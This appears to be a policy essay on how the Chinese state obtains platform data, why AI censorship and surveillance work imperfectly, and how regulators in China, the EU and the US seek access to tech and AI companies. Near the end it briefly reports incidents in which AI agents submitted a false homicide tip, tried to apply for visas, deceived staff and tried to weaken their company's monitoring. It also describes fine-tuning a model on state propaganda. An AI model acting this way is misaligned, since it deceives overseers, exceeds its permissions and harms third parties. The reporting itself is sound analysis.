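In the surveys, most internet users prefer less censorship and better protection of their data, which contradicts the stereotype that Chinese people do not care about privacy. Stockmann told Hendrix that a very large share of users take steps on their phones to protect their data. Nguyen's *Governing Digital China*, a report on the authors' November 2025 talk, says that users post less or switch platforms when controls become stricter, as when a platform requires real-name registration.

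Switching platforms is difficult for users in China. In 2018, 99% of internet users were on WeChat and 64% were on QQ, but Tencent owns both, so someone who left one for the other would still be giving their data to the same company. Only 21% used Weibo. Foreign platforms were not much of an alternative, since only about 12% of internet users got around the firewall to look for political information.

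People can at least choose where to talk about politics. Stockmann and Luo found that Weibo and Tieba, Baidu's discussion forum, encouraged more political posts than WeChat did. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, which describes the EU-funded research project behind the survey, attributes this to the platforms' design. Weibo is built for sharing information in public, while WeChat is built around private relationships, which tends to discourage political expression.

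Users have less choice with payments. Stockmann told Hendrix that Alibaba has almost a monopoly with Alipay, although Tencent's payment service has become a major competitor. Posting less hides a person's opinions better than their habits, because paying for lunch or a train ticket still leaves a record, and even reading social media produces metadata, such as what they opened and when.

Kuo's *Governing Digital China, with Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo* (2026), another interview with Stockmann and Luo, reports that convenience routinely overrides people's stated privacy preferences. The book's clearest example is the credit scores that Alibaba and Tencent calculate from users' transactions. Users worried about privacy, but the prospect of a loan mattered more to them, especially if traditional banks had ignored them. In the communities most integrated into Alibaba's financial services,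 people were almost certain to supply data for these scores. Because users rarely reach the limit of what they will tolerate, that limit gives a company little leverage in bargaining with the state.

The surveys also suggest that the state benefits from holding back. Stockmann and Luo's *Implications for Political Trust* (2025) found that people who experienced discussion on WeChat as less controlled and more diverse trusted the central government more. The pattern held for political discussion, on other platforms and when censorship changed over time. The paper concludes that openness makes the government look benevolent. But people who already trust the government may notice less censorship or mind it less, and a correlation cannot easily separate this explanation from the paper's.

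Open online discussion did not seem to threaten the state much either. CORDIS reports no evidence that people who saw online discussion as lively and diverse were more likely to join contentious political action. Faced with a local problem, they were more likely to complain to the media or boycott a company's products. This makes it more plausible that officials would choose to allow some discussion, though social media could still help people organise a protest they had already decided to join.

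Trust in the state was also highest where Alipay was most embedded in daily life, according to Kuo. Stockmann and Luo attribute this to people's beliefs about their data. Where residents knew credit scores mainly as a way to get loans, they thought the data was unlikely to be used politically and were more willing to support the state's role in social credit, a collection of schemes for rating and punishing people and companies. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, based on a separate survey of 2,209 internet users in early 2018, likewise found that people knew the commercial ratings better than local governments' ratings.

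Users' support, in other words, rests on a belief about what happens to their data that they have no way of checking.

### Promises that companies cannot prove

The political scientist Lizhi Liu attributes companies' struggle to reassure their users to a commitment problem. Unlike a barrel of oil, which only one person can burn, the same data can serve any number of people, and copying it is easy and hard to detect. A company that holds someone's records therefore cannot credibly promise never to give them to its government, and the government cannot credibly promise never to misuse them.

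The problem exists in democracies too, but independent courts and a free press make such promises easier to believe. In 2016 Apple openly refused the FBI's request to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to an attacker in San Bernardino. Open refusal is riskier under an authoritarian government. Russia banned the messaging app Telegram for two years after the company refused to share its encryption keys. In China, its second-largest iPhone market, Apple chose to comply with the law on storing data locally. It began building a data centre operated by a company that the Guizhou provincial government had helped to found, and in 2018 it moved the keys to Chinese users' iCloud accounts into the country.

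Liu accepts that a company may refuse to hand over data even if it cannot prove that it will, because disclosure would damage its reputation and its interests differ from the state's. This fits the idea of a bottom line well. But users respond to what they believe, and they may leave a company that is quietly resisting the security services and stay with one that is quietly helping them. Companies therefore gain at least as much from reassuring users as from resisting the state.

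Companies that operate abroad have more to lose, because foreign users and regulators also react to suspected disclosure. Liu describes a dilemma in which close ties to the Chinese government protect a company at home but make it look dangerous overseas. TikTok, for example, tried to show its independence by storing American data outside China and barring Chinese engineers at its parent company, ByteDance, from using the data. This did not satisfy the Trump administration, which ordered ByteDance in August 2020 to give up TikTok's American business. If nobody believes a company's claims of independence, it has less reason to keep its distance from the government.

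### The campaign that began in 2020

Most of the evidence in *Governing Digital China* predates a drastic change in how the state treated platforms. In *Agility Over Stability* (2021), Angela Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, explains both the change and the earlier leniency. Zhang starts with the leaders' lack of information. They have great power but little time or technical knowledge, so they leave most decisions to specialised agencies, which compete for jurisdiction and often fail to pass on bad news. As long as the leaders favour innovation, no agency wants to be the one that obstructs it.

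The companies take advantage of this by lobbying, exploiting gaps between agencies and selling shares to members of the political elite, who then have a stake in protecting them. Regulation stays lax until public anger threatens social stability. The leaders then mobilise the entire bureaucracy, and the courts do little to restrain it. Zhang compares this pattern to "bang-bang control" in engineering, in which a controller switches abruptly between two extremes.

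The switch came after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulation in a speech in October 2020. Ma's financial technology company, Ant Group, which runs Alipay, was about to launch the largest share offering in history, and the authorities made it cancel 48 hours beforehand. The following year, the antitrust authority fined Alibaba almost $2.8 billion, and Alibaba responded by thanking the regulator. Regulators also opened a cybersecurity review of Didi two days after it listed its shares in New York. Three years earlier, Didi had refused to give its data to transport officials in Guangdong. Zhang writes in a later book, *High Wire*, that by March 2022 Chinese technology giants had lost $2 trillion in market value from their peak.

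The $50 million that the invented platform stood to lose by complying is trivial compared with threats of this size. The campaign also suggests that companies may have been able to refuse earlier demands because the leaders were not paying attention or because powerful shareholders protected them, rather than because users might leave. A leader can start paying attention and can remove those shareholders, so the companies' protection would have been much weaker than the book implies.

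In Zhang's account, public anger at the platforms gives the state a reason to attack them, whereas in popular corporatism users' preferences help platforms stand up to the state. Stockmann and Luo's own results fit Zhang's possibility, since they found that citizens were much more supportive of the state's involvement in social credit than of the companies'. People who want privacy from a company may be happy for the government to discipline it, and may not ask what data the government takes in the process.

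Still, the campaign was mostly about monopoly, finance, labour and foreign listings. The leaders showed that they can punish a platform severely, but we cannot tell from the campaign how much user data the platforms handed over afterwards. Stronger regulation also does not mean that one agency's data is shared across the state, because agencies competing for jurisdiction have reasons to keep data to themselves. Zhang expected companies to keep lobbying and saw a risk that they would capture their regulators.

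### When the state chooses to bargain

Stockmann and Luo argue that the state chooses between an open mode, which leaves room for companies and users to influence policy, and a controlled mode, in which it imposes its will, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. On this account, evidence of a harsh campaign doesn't refute popular corporatism. They also argue that the state has to return to the open mode if it wants innovation and public trust.

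The swings between loosening and tightening have been smaller under Xi Jinping than under his predecessor, Hu Jintao. When Stockmann spoke to Hendrix in January 2026, Stockmann saw a little more opening in response to economic pressure but thought an insecure leadership could also move to full command and control, even if much of the population was unhappy.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the theory can explain a company's refusal by saying the state was in open mode and its compliance by saying the state was in controlled mode. The theory would be more useful if it predicted which demands officials would drop and how much lost growth they would accept first. The campaign suggests they would accept a lot. More recent evidence from inside the companies would help, but fieldwork has become much harder, and Stockmann told Hendrix that researchers can no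 longer carry out this kind of survey in China.

If the state chooses how it obtains data, then companies can refuse only because officials have given them that power, and officials can withdraw it. They are most likely to do so in a crisis, when a ruler also most wants to know who is organising against him. The power to refuse may still matter in ordinary times, because a ruler who has to negotiate for each new data feed will get fewer of them.

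The state's role as a customer also does not settle how far platforms can limit what it obtains, because the state can cancel a supplier's share offering two days before the launch. *Governing Online Platforms Through Informal Subcontracting* (2026), an article in *Modern China*, describes the relationship as a form of subcontracting. A subcontractor often knows more about the job than the firm that hires it and may win concessions on price and method, but it usually cannot decide whether the job gets done.

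### Whether partnership spreads power

Under popular corporatism, unlike under pure command, a few people can refuse the state. Stockmann and Luo identify Tencent, Sina, Alibaba and Baidu as the key players, so only a small number of executives have this power. These companies resisted requests to pool their loan data centrally and received more lenient treatment than other companies, but smaller platforms have less to bargain with.

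Sina and Tencent monitor online content for local governments, and according to Nguyen, platforms with more insider access tend to face less censorship. A company can therefore earn leverage, and more freedom of speech for its users, by helping officials monitor what those users say. Popular corporatism may limit censorship more than it limits surveillance, and an opponent of the government who uses the extra freedom could be in greater danger as a result.

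Other writers put more weight on how state and corporate power combine. In an earlier article, Lv and Luo urged researchers studying the political effects of technology in China to look at the internet giants' "unchecked technological power" as well as the government. *Disrupting the Chinese state* describes a growing symbiosis between large internet companies and the political sphere. Rolf and Schindler (2025) see something similar in China and the United States, where states use platforms to extend their reach abroad and platforms use state support to expand.

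Both descriptions can be true of the same company. Its interests conflict with the state's when officials want data that users would leave the platform to protect, and in those cases the partnership gives it a reason to resist. On much else, the company and the state agree. The state gives large platforms market access, favourable policies and subsidies, and both sides gain when more people use the platforms for more of their lives. Neither has much reason to tell users what the other receives. Where the two agree, users face a company and a government that are more powerful together than either would be alone.

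AI could change the balance between the state and the platforms. Officials became clients of the platforms partly because they lacked technical expertise, and language models now supply some of it. A security agency that can build its own monitoring system with one consultant, as in Mali, needs fewer of a platform's engineers, although it still needs the platform's data and audience. But the state may come to depend on AI companies instead. Luo told Hendrix that China is treating AI almost exactly as it once treated the internet, with state-backed investment funds and a few selected winners that rely on the state for money and data.

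Few other governments could copy the arrangement. Stockmann told Hendrix that it is expensive because the state must pay companies enough to make cooperation profitable. The research found similar incentives from some governments in Vietnam and Singapore, but little evidence that the full model exists outside China. Poorer autocrats have to rely more on threats, which may get them less data from foreign platforms that can leave the country but more from local platforms that cannot.

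Even when users limit what the state obtains, they may help entrench its power. Stockmann and Luo argue that partial openness serves both the state and the public better than complete control, because it supports growth and strengthens trust in the central government. If so, a ruling party that takes less data than it could may face less pressure to give up power.

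## The view that AI gives repressive states unreliable information

When a state compels a platform to hand over data, it gets what users have written, which may not be what they think. People who expect officials to read their posts choose their words carefully, so software trained on those posts learns from guarded statements. Some political scientists conclude that repression degrades the data a repressive state needs for its AI. Others point out that even with honest data, a system searching for people planning protests will mostly flag other people, because those planning protests are so rare.

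### The authoritarian data problem

Software that detects forbidden posts usually learns from posts already labelled as acceptable or sensitive. In a repressive country, sensitive examples are scarce because censors delete some and people are afraid to write others. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He argues that the more a state represses its citizens, the less useful information its training data contain and the worse its AI performs.

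Suppose that one post in 1,000 would criticise the government if people felt free to write it, or 10,000 posts in ten million. If fear prevents 99% of these, 100 are left. If the state collected a hundred times as many posts, it would again have 10,000 critical ones, but all of them would come from the one critic in a hundred who writes anyway. Those people may be unusually brave, careless or fond of wordplay, and the software would be trained on how they complain rather than how everyone else would.

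This matters most in a crisis. Molly Roberts, who has written with Yang, told Truex that people who normally censor themselves may suddenly say what they think, and that a model that wasn't trained on such posts cannot reliably block them.

Propaganda also distorts what models learn. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, with software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two had learned very different associations with democracy, freedom and collective action. In a later experiment described by Fortune (2026), researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 13B model further training on just 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80% of the time, its answers were then friendlier to Beijing than the original model's. After 64,000 items, it described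 China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

A ministry that asked such a model what citizens think of their government might get its own propaganda back. But this experiment does not show that the model would be bad at censorship, because a model that describes China as democratic can still identify a protest slogan.

### Testing a censor's AI

Yang tested the argument about censorship. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, reports that Yang used 10 million Weibo posts and a model that a Chinese social media company had used to score posts for political sensitivity. Farrell does not know how Yang obtained the model.

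Cory Doctorow's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* gives more detail on the design. The posts dated from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before the authorities made platforms censor discussion of it, so Yang treated them as a fair picture of what people thought. The company's model identified which posts a censor would later have blocked. Yang could then simulate different levels of repression by varying how much people hid or falsified their views, and see how the AI performed at each level. The experiment therefore did not measure how repressed the users actually were.

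The AI became less accurate as simulated repression increased, and it was least accurate in a simulated crisis in which people stopped hiding their views. Adding more posts of the same kind to its training data barely helped. Adding posts by Chinese-language users on Twitter, which China does not censor, helped considerably, but the AI remained much less accurate than one trained on the full set of honest posts.

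Farrell and Doctorow give no figure for the fall in accuracy, and Yang's abstract reports only its direction. The size matters because a censor whose accuracy drops from 95% to 90% is still useful, while one that drops to 60% would let through much of what it was meant to stop.

The design could bias the result either way. Weibo's users had lived with censorship for years before the pandemic, so they probably held something back even in their freest posts, and the real problem may be worse than the simulated one. But people may also hide their views less thoroughly than the simulation assumed. The company's model is also an imperfect guide to what a censor would block. *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) tested a commercial Chinese censorship system and found a notable gap between its decisions and those of human censors.

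### Which mistakes to make

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a problem that would persist even if everybody wrote honestly. If a ruler sets a strict threshold for flagging people, the system misses opponents, but loosening it flags innocent people, who may become angry enough to turn against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

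Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising protests. With a loose threshold, the system catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With a strict threshold, it catches 40% and wrongly flags 0.01%.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 900 | 400 |
| Organisers missed | 100 | 600 |
| Other people flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
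| Organisers as a share of those flagged | 0.9% | 29% |

The loose threshold catches 500 more organisers but produces about 99,000 more false alarms, or roughly 200 for each extra organiser. If checking a name takes five minutes, a staff of 50 can check the strict list in under two and a half hours but needs 21 working days for the loose one. Officials could skip the checks and act on every name on the loose list, but 99% of the people they punished would not be organisers.

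Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI can only move this trade-off, and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". A perfect system may be impossible, but the arithmetic does not rule out one that is good enough for a ruler's purposes. Suppose the ministry runs a second test on everyone on the loose list, using different data but with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, 810 organisers and about 1,000 other people remain. That is twice as many organisers as the strict threshold catches, with the same number of false alarms.

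In practice, different tests make some of the same mistakes. A waiter who works beside the main square, for example, will look suspicious in both location data and payment records. How much a second source of data helps therefore has to be measured, and cannot be inferred from how rare dissidents are.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons to doubt that better AI will solve the problem. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, by inventing slang or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on last month's data goes out of date. Officials also manipulate the figures. A local government may suppress alerts when Beijing demands stability and inflate them when Beijing demands vigilance.

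A central government that takes data directly from platforms can bypass some of those local officials. It still needs someone to label which past incidents were real threats so the software can use them, and that person may distort the labels to protect their career.

### Tightening and loosening in China

According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the dilemma makes Chinese policy swing between extremes. Local officials apply controls too broadly to avoid unrest, public anger builds, and Beijing abruptly loosens the rules. They call this "threshold whiplash", and their main example is the end of China's zero-COVID policy.

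During the pandemic, an app in China gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. Some people went into quarantine because of errors in a phone company's location data, and they had no workable way to appeal. In November 2022, protests against the lockdowns broke out in several cities, and demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December, the government announced the biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began.

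The health codes produced false alarms, but they screened for possible infection, not dissent. People were also protesting against lockdowns, which would have been unpopular however accurate the codes were. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention the economic and administrative strain that preceded the reversal. While the health rules loosened, the authorities detained or pressured some protesters. Nothing in the episode suggests that Beijing became more reluctant to flag political opponents.

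The example from Henan province fits the theory even less well. When people could not withdraw their savings from rural banks in 2022, local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. The officials knew whom they wanted to stop, so this was an abuse of the system rather than a misjudged threshold. The incident showed the public that officials could manipulate the codes, which may have lost the government some trust.

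Some of China's tightening and loosening may be deliberate. According to an event summary by the National Endowment for Democracy, virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around the internet firewall, often work in China until a politically sensitive moment, when access is cut off. On this reading, officials tolerate some VPN use until they see a reason to stop it. Whiplash would instead mean that they loosen controls because false alarms have angered people.

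Public records are little help in distinguishing the two explanations. Since March 2022, large Chinese platforms have had to register details of their recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator, and Anastasopoulos and Lian read these filings as showing a continual struggle over how much error to accept. But recommending videos is a different task from identifying dissidents, so the filings are weak evidence about the thresholds police use.

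### What automated censorship can and cannot read

AI is better at removing a known phrase than at understanding a new one. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) gives an example from September 2025 in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the exchange surged on Chinese platforms until the authorities suppressed it. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke containing the word "immortality". The message stayed on the sender's computer but disappeared from their phone, and the colleague never received it.

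Law says AI can scan huge amounts of text, images and video in real time, so platforms can block material before it spreads instead of deleting it afterwards. However, much of this work doesn't require sophisticated AI. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* reports that platforms generally use keyword lists to censor automatically. Such a list can block a joke about immortality once someone has added that word.

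AI censorship is weaker when people use irony, puns or words that sound like a banned one. According to Law, human reviewers still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. Leaked documents show that the surveillance and censorship technology China exports also relies on people. AI flags suspicious users or traffic, and analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity. Law says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the cost of public security. A Taiwanese defence institute put China's spending on "stability maintenance" at $198.5 billion in 2019, more than the country's official military budget.

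Language models could detect disguised messages better than keyword lists because they can use the surrounding words. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, examined a leaked dataset for training such a model. He told TechCrunch that a model trained on it would make state control of information significantly more efficient and precise.

These models have had mixed results in tests. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), a paper on offensive Chinese posts disguised with similar-sounding words, cites earlier findings that language models struggle with such substitutions and with emoji. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several models on coded language in real Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the largest share of the coded reviews but raised more false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B was most often right when it flagged a review, and DeepSeek-V3.2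 best balanced finding coded reviews with avoiding false alarms. Choosing among these models involves the same trade-off as choosing a threshold.

Most of the models in that test were small, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so its results probably understate what a state could do now. But people planning a protest in code have more reason to change their vocabulary than people complaining about a restaurant. Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *SinoGlyphBench* (September 2026) tests whether language models used for moderation can handle Chinese characters whose appearance has been altered.

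Law writes that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read." This was truer of older systems, which might need thousands of labelled examples of a new slogan. An official can now describe the slogan to a language model in a sentence and tell it what to remove. Blank sheets of paper would probably get past such a model at first, but perhaps not for long.

A censor can also respond to a crisis without understanding individual posts. When a brutal case of teenage bullying led to street protests in China, Weibo blocked searches about the incident, according to the China Media Project. This suppresses a lot of harmless conversation, but a government trying to stop a protest may accept that.

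Poor censorship software can still be useful for surveillance. Cao and colleagues concluded that the commercial system they tested was best at profiling users and categorising information on a large scale. Such a system might misjudge a single post but still detect, from hundreds of posts, that the writer often discusses labour disputes.

### Records that are harder to fake

Yang's experiment concerned what people post. People who keep their opinions off a platform still leave records of their payments, travel and contacts, so a ruler who compels access to those records might learn things that people don't reveal in their posts.

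Contacts are especially useful because they shrink the group the state has to search. Suppose the police already know some organisers and obtain a list of 1,000 people who often message them, 50 of whom are also organisers. At its loose setting, the system from the city example would flag 45 of the 50 and about 10 of the other 950. More than four in five of those flagged would be organisers, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when the system searched the whole city.

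This is consistent with the view of Anastasopoulos and Lian, who accept that AI can confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect, but think it is much less reliable for finding suspects among millions of ordinary people. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a one-person demonstration. Contact records can make finding suspects more like confirming a known one, at least for protests that grow out of existing networks. They would be less useful against a crowd of strangers who are all angry about the same lockdown.

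People can falsify behaviour too, but this is usually harder. An organiser can pay cash and leave the phone at home, though in a city where almost nobody does so, this may itself look suspicious. A ruler who relies on such signs will also flag people who aren't hiding anything, such as those whose phone batteries have died.

These records reveal much less about how people feel. A record of a ride to a city square does not show whether the passenger went to protest or to have lunch, and people who quietly resent the government may spend money just as its supporters do. Platform records are therefore more useful for finding a known opponent's friends than for learning how many people would join the opposition.

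A state can also gather information in person. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes how payment and transport systems feed data into Chinese surveillance, but it adds that the party's control also rests on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. People in these roles may hear things that residents never write down, but they also have grudges and career worries, which can bias their reports in ways that software was supposed to avoid.

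### Learning from freer countries

The Twitter result in Yang's experiment suggests another remedy. A repressive state can train its AI on what people write where they have less to fear. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) finds it ironic that openness in democracies could improve censorship elsewhere. Today's language models are already trained on text from around the world, so a censor who starts with one may need far fewer domestic examples.

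Law doubts that foreign text helps much, because people in China discuss politics differently from Chinese speakers abroad and use coded language that outsiders may not understand. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write as plainly as they can, so that the state cannot collect their coded language there. This advice would do little against a state that can demand private messages from domestic platforms, where people use that language every day.

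Models built in democracies also have this problem. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) find in *Nature* that institutions can influence AI systems they do not regulate by shaping the material those systems learn from. In an example Yang gives, ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked in Chinese than in English. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so text written under censorship is hard to avoid in Chinese training data.

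No model can recover opinions that nobody has expressed. A ruler could encourage people to express more of them by punishing less, and Gehlbach and colleagues argued in an early version of their paper that the dictator's dilemma disappears if a ruler can adjust punishment to produce any level of self-censorship. Real rulers have much less control, since people who remember an earlier crackdown may stay quiet long after the rules have softened. Farrell notes that some governments instead run opinion polls whose results only officials see. But frightened people may give careful answers to pollsters too.

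### Fear without accuracy

A ruler may not care that most of the people on a list are innocent. Frightening 100,000 people could deter many others who were never flagged, even if the ruler does not know who those others are.

The city example shows how this could work. If officials punish everyone flagged at the loose threshold, an organiser has a 90% chance of punishment and anyone else has a 1% chance, so organising raises a person's risk by 89 percentage points. At the strict threshold, organising raises the risk by only about 40 points. The loose threshold therefore gives people a stronger reason not to organise, even though almost none of the people it flags are organisers.

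This calculation leaves out the anger of the 100,000 and their families. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that citizens learn from false alarms that obedience will not keep them safe. A single 1% risk may not change many people's minds, but if a ruler repeated the search every month and the errors were independent, about 11% of innocent people would be flagged at least once in a year.

Fear of surveillance can also keep people quiet when the system catches hardly anyone. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. People who believe that the state reads everything may censor themselves even where it isn't reading. But the bluff weakens once they see the system make obvious mistakes. The fear also makes people hide their views, which brings back the authoritarian data problem.

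A ruler whose surveillance gives him poor information or fails to deter people can still stay in power if enough armed people obey him. After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to find women who broke its hijab rules, but many women continued to break them. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

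## The view that state access is needed to hold powerful companies to account

Limiting what a government can see inside a company also limits the wrongdoing it can correct. In 2014, officials in Portland, Oregon, tried to catch Uber drivers who were working illegally by hailing rides themselves. Uber had a tool called Greyball that identified likely officials, partly from where they opened the app and which payment cards they used, and showed them cars that did not exist. The New York Times revealed Greyball in 2017, and Uber then said it would stop using it against regulators.

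People who want more state access think that power can concentrate in companies as it can in governments, and that a regulator who sees only what a company chooses to show cannot hold it to account. Shareholders may be no better able to do so. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders will control 50.1% of shareholder votes after its planned share offering. An independent trust can elect most of the board, but members of the public who buy shares may have little say in major decisions.

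### How data adds to market power

Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that an AI company's market power depends less on the size of any one dataset than on how several advantages combine. The company holds data, decides who else may use it, and collects more whenever people use its products. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

Google has all of these advantages. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Google trains its AI models on this video but has told other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms of service. It also builds the models into its search engine, where some two billion people's searches help to improve them. Rivals can buy data elsewhere, but few start-ups could afford the $60 million deals that Reddit, a discussion site, made with both OpenAI and Google for a regular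 supply of its users' posts.

Some economists and lawyers whom Radsch cites doubt that the advantage lasts. Rivals can often substitute one source of data for another, many people use several services at once, and extra data may bring diminishing returns. Suppose a product's error rate falls with the square root of the amount of data, and a company with 100 million users makes errors 2% of the time. A rival with 10 million users would make them 6.3% of the time. Once both have ten times as much data, the rates fall to 0.6% and 2%. The gap has then shrunk from 4.3 points to 1.4, and as the data keeps growing, users eventually stop noticing the difference.

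The advantage lasts longer when a product learns from each individual user as well as from its users as a whole. Someone whose chatbot remembers two years of their work will be slow to switch, even to a better one, and the product keeps improving as it learns from those who stay. Radsch thinks dominance is more likely in such cases.

Most of the evidence on whether a particular company benefits in this way is inside the company. A competition authority usually examines one market at a time, such as search, so it can miss an advantage that comes from moving search data into a chatbot. Radsch argues that regulators need transparency laws to see such transfers. This argument is persuasive even if the doubters are right about most companies, because an authority needs the same records whether it ends up clearing a company or accusing it.

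### What regulators want to see

Regulators mostly ask for ranking rules, risk assessments, safety tests and incident records. A ranking rule determines which post, product or driver comes first. An online shop may put its own goods at the top, and a ride-hailing company may send the best fares to drivers who accept low pay. To outsiders, either pattern can look like chance. A regulator who has the rule and can run it on invented shoppers or drivers can find out whether the rule produces the pattern.

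In a risk assessment, a company describes the harm its service could do and how it is trying to prevent that harm. The assessment may be most useful later, because a company that has written down a danger cannot easily say that nobody foresaw it. Safety tests check how an AI model behaves, for example whether it will help someone make a biological weapon. The testers write the questions, so the results need not involve any real user.

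Incident records show what went wrong. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic revealed in October 2026 that its AI agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had submitted a false homicide tip in Philadelphia. The same month, OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. The public learned of these incidents because the companies disclosed them. If disclosure is optional, a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look.

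Most of this is system data, which an inspector can often examine without learning who any user is. Access to it can still cause political harm, because a government that knows exactly how a social network ranks posts can tell the company what to change and so alter what millions of people read.

### Rules in China, the European Union and the United States

China's algorithm filing rules, in force since 1 March 2022, apply to recommendation services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching such a service, the company must tell the internet regulator what type of algorithm it uses and what for, and submit an assessment of the algorithm's risks. Since August 2023, public generative AI services with the same potential influence have also had to file and undergo a security assessment.

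Some of the Chinese rules on algorithms would be welcome in a democracy. Users can turn off personalised recommendations, platforms may not set unfairly different prices based on people's habits, and companies that assign work by algorithm must protect workers' pay and rest. But the rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values". The regulator can use its knowledge of an algorithm to protect delivery drivers or to suppress a news story, and the public sees only part of each filing.

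The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess their risks and pay for an independent audit every year, and publish reports on both. The European Commission can inspect their premises and make them explain their algorithms. Regulators may use data they obtain under the Act's data access article only to check compliance with the Act. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request data that is not public. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

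The EU's AI Act covers companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Makers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

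The United States relies more on investigations after something has gone wrong. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. These demands are compulsory, but if a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce them.

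The outside audits are voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of each model, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

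The accord therefore gives the state very little access. The auditors report to the board committee, and the accord does not require a company to show their findings to a regulator or the public. A June 2026 executive order is similarly limited. It invites companies to give security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks but does not let the government block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

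Some stronger American measures exist or are under discussion. The White House's AI task force has told the industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess powerful models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Lau and colleagues write that the draft would override some state laws, including California's, and that safety advocates consider it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress.

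### When the evidence is a private conversation

Some harms are hard to investigate without reading what users wrote. On the day of the FTC subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. If a chatbot has encouraged a teenager to self-harm, the best evidence is the conversation, which may also include the names of the teenager's school, parents and doctor. Incident logs can also expose third parties, as a log of a security agency using Claude to track dissidents might contain the dissidents' names.

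Removing the account name is not enough to hide who a user is. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Chatbot conversations are usually longer and more personal than searches.

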